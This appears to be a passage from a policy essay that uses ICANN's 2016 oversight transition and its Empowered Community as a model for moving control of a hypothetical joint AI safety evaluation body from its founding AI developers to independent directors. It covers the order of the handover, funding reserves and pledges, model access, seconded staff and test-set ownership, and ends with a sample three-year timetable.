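The transfer moved quickly once ICANN submitted the plan in March 2016. NTIA hired Harvard's Berkman Center to review the plan independently, and approved it 90 days after starting its own review, meeting its target. The contract expired on 30 September 2016 (Congressional Research Service, 2016), the last day of the second spending ban and exactly 16 years after the original deadline.

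### Who can correct ICANN now

Some of the delay was useful. NTIA treated ICANN's accountability as "directly linked" to the transfer and would not give up oversight until the community had settled both. A working group tested its proposals against 37 things that could go wrong, such as ICANN running out of money, being captured by one group, or changing its own structure to escape its obligations.

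The working group's solution was the Empowered Community, a legal entity that acts for five groups within ICANN, one of which represents governments. It formally appoints every director except ICANN's president, who has a seat automatically. It can also remove any of those directors, or all of them at once, according to BTW Media's *The empowered community that is not a member*. ICANN's working group noted that, under California law, a body with the statutory power to appoint a nonprofit's directors can also remove them.

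The community can reject ICANN's budget and strategic plans, block ordinary changes to the by-laws and inspect the accounts. Changes to the most important by-laws need approval from both the community and three quarters of the board.

According to Domain Incite, a decision by the community needs at least three groups in favour and no more than one against, so a 3–1 vote passes and a 3–2 vote fails. No single group can block the others. When the community considers challenging a board decision that followed governments' advice, the governments' group cannot take part in the decision.

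These powers let outsiders correct ICANN without running it, because they can reject a budget but not write one. A joint AI body could have a similar community of universities, consumer groups, smaller developers and public authorities. It is less clear how well the powers work in a serious dispute. Digital Watch's *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017) describes the community's first forum, which discussed moving some duties from one board committee to another.

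In ICANN's case, a government gave up control, and an industry might find that much harder. NTIA lost a power it had never used to refuse anything, while a developer could lose the ability to stop a finding that delays its product. Giving up control also made it less awkward for the United States to oppose other governments' control of the internet, since it no longer kept a special role for itself. ICANN had been doing the work for years, so it was ready to continue alone. Its history is therefore more useful for designing a handover than for predicting whether AI companies would complete one.

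### A design that allows a partial handover

The parts on numbers and protocols were ready long before the part on domain names, but NTIA waited for a single combined plan. An AI body could instead hand over each function when it was ready. Nguyen and colleagues, writing on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, propose a structure that would make this easier. They would separate three functions, both in organisation and in funding:

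| Function | What it covers | Who would pay or do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety specifications | Defining what "safe" and "tested" mean | Only money from outside the AI industry |
| Infrastructure | Building and maintaining shared testing tools | Developers could pay, through an engineering body such as MLCommons |
| Evaluation | Testing the models | Institutions with a record of serving the public interest |

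One proposal for evaluation is to pair an institution like RAND, which has long done classified research, with one like the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil and political rights. The two would coordinate existing evaluators in governments, nonprofits and universities.

Under this design, SAFA's founders could give up control of the specifications immediately, keep paying for the tools, and transfer evaluation once the new evaluators had staff and secure computers. The specifications are a good place to start because writing them does not require access to unreleased models.

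Specifications are also cheap. A hypothetical $200 million budget might include $10 million for specifications, $90 million for tools and $100 million for evaluation. Foundations or a government could probably provide the $10 million, and the companies would then have no financial hold over the specifications.

Nguyen and colleagues do not say where the neutral money would come from. They want "no dollar generated by an AI company" to influence the specifications. A strict reading would rule out a levy on developers, and perhaps gifts from people who made their fortunes in AI. Government money would meet the condition but could bring political pressure. A small endowment from several unconnected foundations seems safer, although it might be slow to raise.

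Industry control of the tools is riskier than it looks. If the shared software could test only finished products, evaluators would tend to test nothing else. Evaluators should have the right to add their own tools and to inspect the code of the shared ones.

The founding companies might also stop after the first step, gaining good publicity for giving up the specifications while keeping control of evaluation indefinitely. A partial handover therefore needs a date for transferring the rest.

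### Which powers should move first

Founders should transfer control over publication first, because they can do it with one clause in the charter and nobody can take back a finding once it is public. The body can then also report publicly when a founder misses a payment or blocks an appointment, which makes every later step harder to stall.

The founders might reasonably worry that early tests will be unreliable and could unfairly damage a product. To reduce this risk, the body could give the company time to correct factual errors and could label its results provisional, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. They also suggest that it certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model on one day, which would limit the damage from a mistaken test result.

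Outsiders should gain the power to appoint directors within months of the transfer of the right to publish, because that right is of little use if the people using it owe their jobs to the founders. The directors can then hire the chief executive and decide what to examine, so those powers move at the same time. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest organisations, partly because other countries would be reluctant to accept the judgments of an American body funded by industry.

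The budget comes next. If the founders handed over several years' money while they still controlled the board, their appointees could spend it or commit it to long contracts. The founders should sign binding pledges first and hand over the money only after independent directors are in place.

Founders who keep the power to amend the charter can take back every other power they hand over. But if new directors could amend it alone, they might expand the body's work well beyond what the companies agreed to fund. The power should therefore be divided. From the first day, the founders should need outsiders' consent to change the clauses on publication, appointments or the timetable, much as ICANN's board needs its community's approval to change the most important by-laws. The founders could keep a veto over changes to the body's purpose for two years. When that veto ends, they should also lose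 any say in whether to dissolve the body.

Full control over model access should move last, because it is the hardest to transfer safely. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would become "one of the world's highest-value espionage targets". It would need secure buildings and computers before holding the most sensitive material. Developers could use this requirement as an excuse to delay the transfer, so an outside security assessor should judge whether the body is ready.

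The body needs access to models from the start, because without it the independent board would have nothing to examine. The founding contract should guarantee a minimum level of access, including to models that developers use only internally. Only the power to decide how much more access an evaluation needs would transfer later.

Some developers have already promised a little of this. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a "Paris call" committing them to allow some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed, so one of SAFA's three founders had not made even this general commitment. It was also unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

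### Staff, secrets and test questions

A body can be independent on paper while the developers still control its daily work. Four practical matters need rules before the first transfer.

A new body would probably have to borrow some staff from developers, but there are so few developers that anyone borrowed would be testing the models of either their employer or a close rival. Borrowed staff should therefore build tools and leave judgments about particular models to permanent staff. The body should borrow fewer people each year.

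The body would need a way to replace secondees. Nguyen and colleagues suggest paying for students' education in return for a period of service, along with stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules that discourage evaluators from treating the job as a route into a frontier company. These measures would take years to produce experienced testers, so banning secondees from the first day would leave the body short of staff.

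Developers currently grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements they can negotiate separately with each evaluator. A joint body should use one agreement for all developers. The agreement could protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), security details and instructions for causing harm, but it should state that conclusions about risk are never confidential. A company might get ten working days to request cuts to a report, and an outside arbitrator could settle disputes. If the company missed the deadline, the body would publish the report unchanged. This would avoid the situation METR faced, in which a developer had the right to block a conclusion.

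**Security clearance.** Some findings will be dangerous to publish in full. Nguyen and colleagues want a small group of cleared people within the intelligence community to pass on information about threats, so that evaluators can improve their tests without the government writing them. They would also set up three levels of disclosure from the first day:

- public ratings
- confidential findings for the developer
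- classified details about dangerous capabilities

They want these levels fixed early because officials tend to classify more when nobody has defined the limits.

However, clearance gives the government a new way to control the body, because officials could shut out a critical director by refusing or revoking it. No director should need clearance to vote on a public rating, but at least two independent directors should have it so that somebody outside the government can check whether the classified details really are dangerous.

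**Test sets.** If the body builds up the unseen tests that Hassabis wants, a developer that contributed questions could withdraw permission to use them. The body should therefore own every test its staff and secondees write and have a permanent licence for anything a company donates. If the body closes, the tests should go to another independent evaluator.

Developers can learn the body's test questions even if the body owns them. When a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record every question the evaluators send. Staff seconded from a developer will also remember some of the questions when they return. The body could run its most sensitive tests on computers it controls, or use each question only once, but either would raise its costs.

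### What happens when a funder leaves

The following figures are hypothetical. Four developers each pay $50 million a year towards a joint body's annual budget of $200 million. If one leaves, the body loses a quarter of its income. A reserve of $100 million would buy it some time:

| Who leaves (hypothetical) | Yearly gap | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | $50 million | 2 years |
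| Two developers | $100 million | 1 year |
| All four | $200 million | 6 months |

Rising costs would shorten these periods. If one developer left and the body's costs rose by 10 per cent in the second year, the gap would grow from $50 million to $70 million, and the reserve would run out after about 21 months. Computing costs could easily rise by more than 10 per cent a year.

The founders should each pay an extra $25 million at the start to fund the reserve. If the body instead saved $20 million a year from its normal income, it would take five years to reach $100 million. After the first year, the reserve would protect it against a single departure for less than five months.

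Three-year pledges would help, but less than they seem to. A developer that wanted to leave after one year would still owe $100 million, so the funding gap would not open until the fourth year, and the reserve could then cover it for two years. But if the developer received a damaging report six months before its pledge ended, it would owe only $25 million. All four pledges would also end together, so the companies could negotiate as a group with the whole $200 million at stake.

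Rolling pledges would avoid this. Each January, every developer would commit to funding that year and the next two. A developer that refused to renew would still owe two years' payments under its previous pledge, and the reserve could cover another two. The directors would always have about four years to replace a single funder, so a threat to leave would have much less influence on a vote about next month's report. The developers would have to make the pledges enforceable in court, and even then one in financial trouble might not pay.

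If the companies set up a levy by contract to raise a fixed total, each departure would give the others a stronger reason to leave, because their shares would rise. Suppose four developers split $200 million equally. If one left, the other three would each owe about $67 million instead of $50 million, and if a second left, the remaining two would each owe $100 million.

A levy set by law, similar to the Sarbanes-Oxley fees that pay for audit oversight, would not unravel this way, because a developer could escape it only by leaving the market. But with only four payers, each would still have a lot of influence over lawmakers, who could lower the total. If 1,000 businesses that use frontier models paid the $200 million instead, the average bill would be $200,000, and no single payer would have much influence.

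None of this would protect access to the models, since a company could pay its full share and still refuse to let testers examine them. If one contract covered both funding and access, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, the body could treat a refusal of access as a breach of the whole contract and demand the remaining payments immediately.

### A sample timetable

The timetable below gives the founders three years from the body's launch to transfer control. NTIA needed two and a half years after it announced its conditions, and it had far more people to satisfy. At launch, three of the board's nine seats would be for independent directors.

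| Months after launch | What moves | Safeguard against stalling | How the safeguard could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Publication, and the writing of specifications | Reports go out after 30 days unless the independent directors agree to hold them back | Staff hired by the founders soften the draft before the 30 days begin |
| 6 | Appointments, starting with a majority of seats | An outside panel fills any seat that is still empty | The panel chooses people with long careers in the industry |
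| 12 | The budget | At launch, the founders pay the reserve to an outside trustee, who releases it on this date | Costs outgrow the pledges, and the founders refuse to add more |
| 24 | Charter amendment and dissolution | The founders' veto expires without a vote | The directors change the charter to protect their own jobs |
| 36 | Decisions about deeper access to models | The body publishes "insufficient evidence" when a developer refuses access | Customers ignore the notice, and no law requires access |

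Some of these failures have partial remedies. The outside panel could exclude anyone who had worked for a developer in the previous three years, though it would lose some useful experts. A group like ICANN's Empowered Community could stop directors from entrenching themselves by removing them or rejecting changes to the charter, but it would have to exist before month 24. Only a law could fully solve the problem of access, so the founders should publicly support one when they sign the charter. They could still lobby against it later, but having supported it publicly would make that more embarrassing.

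The dates for transferring control should be deadlines. A serious incident or a new law could bring the next step forward, and a separate panel would have 30 days to decide whether an incident was serious enough. If the panel reached no decision, the step would go ahead. The panel can only act on incidents it hears about, so employees need a confidential way to report them. It would still miss an incident that only a few loyal employees knew about.

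Extending the transfer deadline is the easiest way to stall, because each extension can seem reasonable. Only the independent directors should be able to grant an extension, and only once, for up to six months. The founders could still make an extension hard to refuse by delivering staff records, computers or contracts late. Three months before every transfer, the directors should therefore publish a list of what each founder must deliver. If a founder is late anyway, the directors may have to choose between delaying the transfer and taking over an organisation that cannot yet do its work.

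The founders could also meet every deadline but move the important work elsewhere. They might create another joint body under their own control, or rely on auditors they had chosen, and leave the independent body with little to examine. The charter could require them to submit every frontier model to the independent body for five years, whoever else tests it. That would protect the body's work only for those five years, and it would not bind a developer that had never signed.
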